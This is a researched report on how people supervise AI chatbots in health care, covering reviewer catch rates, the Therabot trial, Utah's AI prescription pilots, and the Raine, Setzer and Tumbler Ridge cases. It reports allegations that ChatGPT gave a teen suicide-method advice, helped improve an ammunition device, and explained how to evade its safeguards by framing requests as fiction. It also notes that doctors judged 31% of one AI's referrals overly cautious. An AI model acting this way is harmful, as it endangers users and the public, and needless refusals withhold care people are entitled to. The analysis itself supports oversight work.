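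Human review can also work very well on transcription. *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence look odd, so they are probably easier to find than a fluent answer that is medically wrong.

A reviewer can also make a good answer worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. In randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 likewise did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. A moderator who is worse than the chatbot at recognising a medical emergency could easily overrule a correct warning.

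### Errors that consist of something missing

A chatbot reply can be harmful without containing a false statement. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child omitted the advice to get urgent help. To notice an omission like this, a reviewer has to think of what the reply should have contained.

Software is especially bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Eight designs each scored pairs of notes, one flawed and one correct. When the flaw was added or altered content, they scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%.

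People seem to miss both kinds of error about equally. The paper notes that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught a quarter to a third of each. It also cites studies of people doing easier tasks. In one, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with a range of 42% to 92%.

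This gives human reviewers an advantage over software, but they can rarely use it if they review only flagged cases, because they never see the omissions that the software overlooks. A company could also give reviewers a small random sample, or have the software check for specific items. When the paper's software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it ranked the notes correctly in about 79% of omission pairs. A similar list for replies to suicidal users might include whether the reply asked about immediate danger and gave a way to reach help.

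The paper cites a study in five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. It isn't clear whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software was too strict.

### Overseers with their own preferences

Oversight can also fail for reasons other than automation bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen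 applicants had performed.

One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men and Germans. The warning evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

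Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly because of their own preferences. Italians, for example, favoured Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

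The experiment paid people to pick strong performers, not to prevent discrimination, so someone whose job was to find unfair recommendations might have done better. But the 13 participants interviewed said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer at a companion app could face the same conflict if a reply that makes a lonely user more dependent also keeps that user subscribed.

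### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is about public agencies, for example courts that use software to predict reoffending. Its argument has three steps:

1. People mostly can't do the checking that the rules expect of them.
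2. The rules nevertheless make flawed systems look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they should have rejected.
3. When a system causes harm, the blame falls on the employee who was supposed to catch the error, and the agency and the developer escape it.

Green wants agencies to be required to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate at all and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the decision.

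The experiments above, except for the cardiology trial, support the first step fairly well. The third step is easy to imagine for chatbots. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide, the company could point out that a moderator paid $2.20 an hour had approved the conversation.

Whether reviewers who catch a third of dangerous replies make people safer depends on whether people would use the product without the oversight rule. People already use general chatbots like ChatGPT without supervision, so catching a third would be an improvement. Illinois bans AI psychotherapy, so replacing the ban with a rule like California's SB 903 would expose more people to the dangerous replies that therapists failed to notice. Green's second step still partly applies to general chatbots, since parents might let a child use an app more freely if its maker advertised that trained staff watch the conversations.

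Defenders of oversight answer that a badly designed check can be replaced with a better one. Sterz and colleagues try to specify what a better check needs in their four requirements for an overseer, described in the first section. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals use a form of flagged review and decide in advance who is accountable for finding the root cause of a failure. That decision would partly address Green's worry about blame. They give no evidence on how many errors their proposal would catch.

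Gaudeul and colleagues also want to keep oversight but stop relying on individuals for it. They recommend that organisations monitor outcomes and check override decisions for bias.

People may also want a human involved for other reasons. After a company closes someone's account, they may want to explain themselves to a person, even one who makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a good argument for appeals, but it gives little support to a rule meant to prevent suicides.

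Green also accepts oversight that is supported by evidence. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a company should have to produce that evidence before it launches a product or may improve the oversight after launch.

### What raises the catch rate

A reviewer with 30 seconds per exchange surely needs more time, but more time alone probably won't be enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, though time pressure appeared to make their resulting estimates worse. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the flawed advice still misled them.

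Chanda and colleagues' doctors wrote down an answer before they saw the AI's, and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. A 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* tested the AI as both the first and the second opinion. Both orders improved on conventional resources, so the order may matter less than one would expect. Having reviewers judge first is still cheap to try, because a company only has to hide the software's risk score until the reviewer has recorded a view.

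Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing uncertainty in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, supplied by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

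That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to flawed advice in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The doctors saw both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the traffic light turns green on a wrong answer, and the reviewer may trust that answer even more, as Chanda and colleagues' doctors trusted wrong answers with convincing citations.

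Asking the AI to explain its answers has mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than doctors without AI. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Step-by-step reasoning may help mainly when the reader knows enough to find the faulty step.

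A chatbot company could measure how often its reviewers miss dangerous conversations by planting invented ones among the real cases. Airport scanners similarly insert fictional images of weapons into real luggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers who misses them. Suppose a reviewer reads 72 flagged cases a day and 2% of them are tests. After 100 tests, or about 14 weeks, the company would know the share of dangerous conversations that reviewer catches to within about ten percentage points. For a team of 1,000, it would know the average to within three points after one day. The invented conversations would have to be realistic, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

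This is more certain to measure the catch rate than to raise it. It would also provide the kind of evidence Green wants, and would take 2% of the reviewers' reading time.

If each reviewer catches a third of dangerous cases and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers together catch 56% and three catch 70%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same cases. In Biro and colleagues' study, three quarters of the doctors missed the ketoacidosis, so a second doctor would often have missed it too. A second reviewer also doubles the cost of review and adds false alarms.

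It seems sensible to let reviewers block a reply or pause a conversation, since they may stop looking carefully if they can't act on what they find. However, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could overrule the AI in every decision, and that did not prevent discrimination. The power to intervene presumably helps most when reviewers know what to look for and won't suffer for using it.

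### From doctors to moderators

None of these experiments tested staff who read chatbot logs, and the results carry over better to some kinds of supervision than to others.

These findings apply most directly to approving replies before they are sent. A moderator who approves a chatbot's replies has the same task as a doctor who approves a draft, but with less expertise and probably less time. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong AI output. On medical questions, moderators would therefore probably catch less than the 33% that doctors caught.

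They would also see errors much less often. Four of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts were flawed, as were half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each exchange would read 720 a day. If 0.05% were dangerous, as in the previous section's example, one would turn up about every three days, and it is harder to stay alert for that long than for 18 drafts.

Reviewing flagged conversations differs more from the experiments. The reviewer isn't using the AI's answer to save effort, and already knows that something in the conversation looked suspicious. Dangerous cases would make up between 4.5% and 32% of the queue in two of the previous section's examples, and the higher figure is similar to the error rates in the experiments. Automation bias may even lead reviewers to confirm too many flags. They may also overlook dangers in the conversation that the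 software did not point out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this tendency among people who rely on automated systems in fields such as aviation.

How well reviewers notice harm also depends on the kind of danger. Moderators may catch most messages in which a user announces a plan to die tonight, because recognising them takes no medical training. It is much harder to recognise that a chatbot has spent three weeks encouraging a delusion. The doctors' experiments provide little evidence about this, because nearly all of them used single messages or short cases with one agreed answer, and psychiatrists rating chatbot replies often can't agree on one.

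## Can licensed clinicians supervise AI therapy and prescribing?

Licensed clinicians can supervise AI in health care, at least on a small scale. Researchers read every message in a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, and in Utah, doctors approve every prescription that an AI renews. Whether this could work for millions of people depends mostly on how much of the AI's work a clinician has to check.

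### The Therabot trial

Dartmouth College researchers built Therabot and trained it on simulated therapy dialogues developed by experts including a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, according to Psychiatric News (2025). Michael Heinz and colleagues then ran a randomised trial and published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health, reports 210 participants. They had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

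Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users with depression. Some of that drop probably had nothing to do with Therabot, since people often join a trial when they feel at their worst and then recover somewhat anyway. Comparing users with people on a waiting list helps account for this. Therabot users in all three groups still improved significantly more than the people waiting, at both four and eight weeks, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*.

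Therabot replied to users without prior approval. According to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*, researcher Nicholas Jacobson personally monitored all the messages for problematic replies. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice.

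The average user sent 260 messages, so the 106 users sent about 27,600. Staff therefore acted about once per 1,000 messages, or once per four users.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of supervision time. Suppose a clinician reads each exchange in 30 seconds and spends an hour on each safety intervention and ten minutes on each correction. Reading takes 130 minutes per user over the four weeks, and the interventions add about ten. The table compares this with weekly 50-minute therapy sessions and with flagged review, in which software sends 1% of exchanges to the clinician, who spends five minutes on each.

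| Arrangement | Clinician time per user over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Weekly therapy without a chatbot | 200 minutes |
| Chatbot, clinician reads everything | 140 minutes |
| Chatbot, flagged review | 23 minutes |

A clinician who reads everything saves only 30% of the time ordinary therapy takes. Reviewing only what the software flags would let a clinician look after almost nine users in the time one therapy patient needs, but it would miss some users in danger. If the software had caught 85% of the safety problems, the most that Ash's classifier could have caught in the study described earlier, staff would have missed about two of the 15.

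### The comparison nobody has made

The trial can't show what would have happened without supervision, because everybody who used Therabot was supervised. Some of the 15 safety interventions may have prevented a suicide attempt. In other cases the user might have called a friend or a hotline anyway. The 13 corrections are just as hard to interpret, since users may ignore bad medical advice. Users may also have behaved differently if they knew researchers were reading their messages.

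Heinz warned that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care, MedPath reports. According to Digital Health Insights, Jacobson makes a similar point about commercial apps, most of which lack the constant oversight his team provided. Their caution seems sensible, but it is a judgement about risk, not a result of the trial. Therabot is also old by now, and a current model might need fewer or different corrections.

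To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would have to give two groups the same chatbot and supervise only one group. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* used this kind of design to study generative AI rather than supervision. It gave 81 people a version of the chatbot Woebot with generative AI and 79 people a version that followed fixed rules, with no other intended difference. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to an automated therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no treatment. Their study compared products, so it doesn't show what a human supervisor would add to either chatbot.

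A trial of supervision would need to be much larger than any of these. If 1% of unsupervised users came to serious harm and supervision halved that, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ethics committee might object to leaving thousands of depressed people unsupervised, although millions of people already use chatbots that way.

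### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged review, in which doctors check less of the AI's work as it builds a track record. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's chatbot would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions.

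The patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The original list had 192 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances.

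Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

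Accounts of these stages differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement sets 250 patients for the whole programme. The drug list has nine classes, so Medical Economics' version would require 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage, in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

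A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Medical Economics, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of it. Doctronic must therefore either lose money on the first stage or have its doctors work very quickly, which gives it a strong financial reason to reach the third stage.

### What 250 clean reviews can prove

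Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% bound on the error rate:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 250 reviews that find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, a service that renewed a million prescriptions would make 12,000 errors. If the next 1,000 reviews also found none, the upper bound would drop to 0.24%. Showing that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 reviews without an error.

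This bound applies to the average renewal, and dangerous drugs may account for only a small share of renewals. If 2% of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner, doctors would have reviewed only five such renewals. Finding no errors in those five would be compatible with an error rate of 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.) Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would largely fix this problem, at nine times the cost.

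The formula also assumes that doctors notice every error. In the previous section's experiment, doctors editing AI drafts missed two thirds of the flawed ones. If Utah's reviewers did the same, 250 reviews without a detected error would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 3.6%. That figure may be lower, because a structured renewal request is probably easier to check than a letter and reviewers may miss fewer errors.

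### The first results

Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The 9% probably overstates the error rate, because a doctor can want more information without having found a dangerous mistake.

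Doctronic then had a second doctor review the disputed cases. For 97% of the AI's recommendations, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. But the second doctor appears to have seen only the disputed cases, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send the second doctor a sample of the renewals the first had approved.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the 9% reflects ordinary differences of opinion between doctors.

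Legion Health, which also has a renewal pilot in Utah, faces stricter rules. Doctors must agree with its AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with its AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's requirements. Legion could still pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.7%.

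Doctronic sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. The state welcomes caution in a new system, but that caution limits the savings. If the same share of cases went to doctors in the third stage, and doctors also reviewed a sample of 5% to 10% of the renewals, they would still handle about a third of all requests.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would reduce the doctors' work, but the first 250 reviews would then be of an older, more cautious version of the AI. A regulator could require a new batch of reviews after each substantial change. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor at Stanford, has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor alters an approved tool without the original level of scrutiny.

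About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Disagreements between the AI and the doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office thought the safeguards would protect typical users, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

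### The doctors' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. The signers argued that a doctor must reassess the patient for each refill, because doses, side effects and other medicines change (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), points out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer only for the first stage, because the pilot is meant to lead to what worried the board, an AI acting without a doctor.

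Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave the example of a blood thinner in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The drug can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last appointment. The AI asks about new medical problems, but a patient may not know about an ulcer or may not think it worth mentioning.

A reviewing doctor could easily miss this too. The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so their review would miss an ulcer that wasn't in the AI's notes. Access to the patient's medical records could help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to make it a condition of the pilot. The state's later slides list better record requirements among its improvements.

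The pilot's defenders can reply that ordinary renewals are often no better. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew a prescription without contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions may well be safer than a busy doctor who just approves the request. To find out, the state would have to measure errors in ordinary renewals as well.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on its scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug is a rather different task from treating an urgent-care complaint such as a sore throat. The state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list.

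Utah has nevertheless expanded the approach. In October 2026 it added three pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, is the first in which an AI writes a patient's initial prescription. It starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which at least reduces its dependence on companies' own doctors.

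### The FDA and supervised products

Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease, and some experts believe Doctronic falls under its authority. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission. An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

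The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2025 to consider generative AI devices for mental health. The agency asked the panel about a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression in adults, first as a prescription device and then as one available without a prescription. Requiring a prescription would involve a clinician at the start of treatment, but it would not ensure that anyone read the conversations afterwards. The committee only advises the FDA, which has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, according to Perrone.

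Some products fit into care that a clinician already provides. The British company Limbic makes a generative AI tool for patients in group therapy in the National Health Service. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) found better results among patients who used it. The research team included Limbic staff, and the study was observational, so part of the difference may come from more motivated patients choosing to use the tool.

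In this arrangement the therapist monitors the patient more than the transcript. The therapist may never see a bad reply from the AI, but meets the patient regularly and might notice if the patient is getting worse.

### Are there enough clinicians?

Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health, which would be about 64 million people. The United States has very roughly 700,000 psychologists, counsellors, therapists and clinical social workers, depending on who is counted. That is about 90 people who have used chatbots for mental health per clinician.

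Many of those people tried a chatbot once or twice. Suppose a quarter of them, 16 million, use one as heavily as the Therabot participants did, and a full-time clinician has 30 hours a week for this work. The table uses the times estimated above and adds a fourth arrangement, in which a clinician spends five minutes per user each week approving one treatment recommendation.

| What the clinician does | Full-time clinicians needed | Share of all clinicians |
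|---|---|---|
| Provides weekly therapy | 444,000 | 63% |
| Reads every exchange | 311,000 | 44% |
| Reviews flagged exchanges | 51,000 | 7% |
| Approves one recommendation a week | 44,000 | 6% |

Having clinicians read everything is impractical because it would take nearly half of the country's clinicians away from their patients. Reviewing flags or approving one recommendation a week looks possible, but it would also reduce the time clinicians have for patients. If each of the 44,000 clinicians needed would otherwise see 30 patients a week, about 1.3 million people would lose their sessions so that 16 million could have a supervised chatbot. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much supervision improves the chatbot, which nobody has measured.

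### The bottleneck argument

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that SB 903, the California bill the governor vetoed, would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of care. Many people turn to a chatbot because they can't find or afford a therapist, or because they want help in the middle of the night. If a therapist has to approve what the chatbot does, the shortage of therapists will limit access to the chatbot too.

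The Therabot trial gives this objection some support. Its control group was on a waiting list, which is roughly what a bottleneck produces, and improved less than the group that got the chatbot. Staff also changed very little of what Therabot did. But Therabot achieved its results under constant supervision, so the trial hardly supports dropping clinicians altogether.

The severity of the bottleneck depends on what therapists would have had to approve. Assuming a therapist costs $100 an hour, approving four weekly recommendations at five minutes each would add about $33 to the monthly cost. That is a lot for a cheap app but far less than the cost of therapy. TechNet's objection is much stronger against the bill's restriction on detecting emotions, which, read strictly, would have ruled out live conversation.

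Companies might also respond by withdrawing supervised therapy apps or making them expensive. Users might then move to general chatbots, which the bill probably didn't cover, and end up with less supervision than before.

Professional associations argue that a licensed person should make clinical decisions and answer for them. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, made this case against the Utah pilot in Fortune (2026), describing medicine as a matter of "judgment, context, and accountability". Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told Perrone that such resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. That may be partly true, but TechNet's members also have money at stake, and neither side's motives show whether patients are safer.

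The stronger argument for having licensed clinicians supervise AI is accountability. A patient can complain about a therapist to a licensing board, which can revoke the therapist's licence. The argument from clinical judgement is weaker, since doctors miss many errors when they review AI drafts. A therapist with five minutes and a transcript can't apply much of the judgement they would use in a session.

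Staged review, in which clinicians supervise closely at first and then step back, suits prescription renewals fairly well because each one ends in a yes or a no and doctors mostly agree on the answer. It is harder to apply to therapy. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* agreed so little that a therapy chatbot could probably never reach Legion's 98%, however good it was. A regulator could instead set a pass mark for narrower decisions on which clinicians agree much more often, such as whether a user in danger needs a person at once.

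## What happens after a reviewer sees a dangerous conversation?

About a dozen OpenAI employees looked at Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The company closed the account but did not call the police. In the suicides of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III, there is no public evidence that any employee read the conversations in time.

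A reviewer who recognises danger can close the user's account or alert a parent, a friend or the police. Research on crisis lines and follow-up calls suggests that contact often helps people who want it. Police visits are riskier. OpenAI's descriptions of its alerts include no results.

### Adam Raine

Raine died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and gave him increasingly specific advice about methods. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports their allegations that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

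If those figures are right, the software had found the danger. A reviewer could have read the 23 highest-scoring messages, at five minutes each, in less than two hours. The parents allege that OpenAI was able to send messages to human reviewers, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

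On the last day of his life, Raine sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations for suicide. His parents say that OpenAI's moderation tool scored it at 0% for self-harm risk, Courthouse News reports. A reviewer who had read the earlier conversations would almost certainly have understood what it showed.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). No reported judgment has decided between the two accounts.

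Both sides' counts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and discuss methods in between. But if ChatGPT did urge Raine to get help 100 times, as OpenAI says, repeating the advice wasn't enough to prevent his death. That is a reason to doubt crisis protocols that only refer users to a hotline, which is all that most of the state laws clearly require, though one death can't show how often the same advice works for other people.

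Raine's family wants age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Software could do most of this. Ending the conversation would have stopped the harmful advice, but it might also have left Raine alone at a bad moment. An alert to his parents would have reached people who could sit with him, but OpenAI did not yet offer one. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also did not refer conversations about self-harm to the police at the time.

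### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer died in Florida in February 2024, after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged he had told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and the service had no way of alerting an adult. Character.AI said that month it had recently added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline when they type certain phrases.

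Setzer's parents had noticed that he was withdrawing and had sent him to a therapist, but these adults, who were best placed to help, didn't know what he was telling the chatbot. This seems to support alerting parents more than having an employee join the chat, since even a one-line alert could have changed what the parents and the therapist asked him about.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she did not decide what caused Setzer's death. Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested Garcia's allegations.

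### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI's software flagged a user's account in June 2025. According to one lawsuit against the company, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O’Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a police referral.

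Some of the employees who reviewed the account wanted to tell the police, but their leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, or someone under him rejected their advice for the sake of the company's image. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that neither Lehane nor public relations played any part in the decision.

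If the reviewers misjudged the danger, better criteria and training might prevent a repeat. If managers overruled them, hiring more reviewers would not help, and a law would have to let reviewers contact the police themselves.

The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. Futurism reports that the families allege OpenAI had invited her back after deactivating her first account. Banning her also meant reviewers no longer knew where to look for her conversations.

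Only part of what she discussed with ChatGPT afterwards is public. The magazine Mother Jones, quoting unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and later advised her on improving it. It also reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. Both claims appear in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

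The lawsuits are still at an early stage. Families of seven victims sued in California in April 2026, and 30 people who were present at the shooting followed in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then filed its own suit. OpenAI has asked the U.S. court to dismiss dozens of the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

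In the most recent ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Corley has not ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent. The logs should help outsiders judge how clear the danger was in June 2025, but the conversations that remain secret may be the most important evidence of that.

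### Would a call to the police have prevented the attack?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to them today. It is less clear what the police would have done with the information.

Police already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had visited her home several times because of her mental health and had sometimes taken her to hospital for assessment, according to DW. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them, but keeping those guns would not have removed the main weapons. According to the provincial police statement *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (B.C. RCMP, 2026), the force had never seized the main gun used at the school, and its origin was unknown. Police had also never seized the shotgun they believe she used at home.

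Still, her chats might have shown the police that she was thinking about shooting people, which is different from knowing that she was ill. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to search for and seize a dangerous person's guns. A search might have found the weapons if she already had them. If she got them later, the police would have had to keep paying attention to her for up to eight months.

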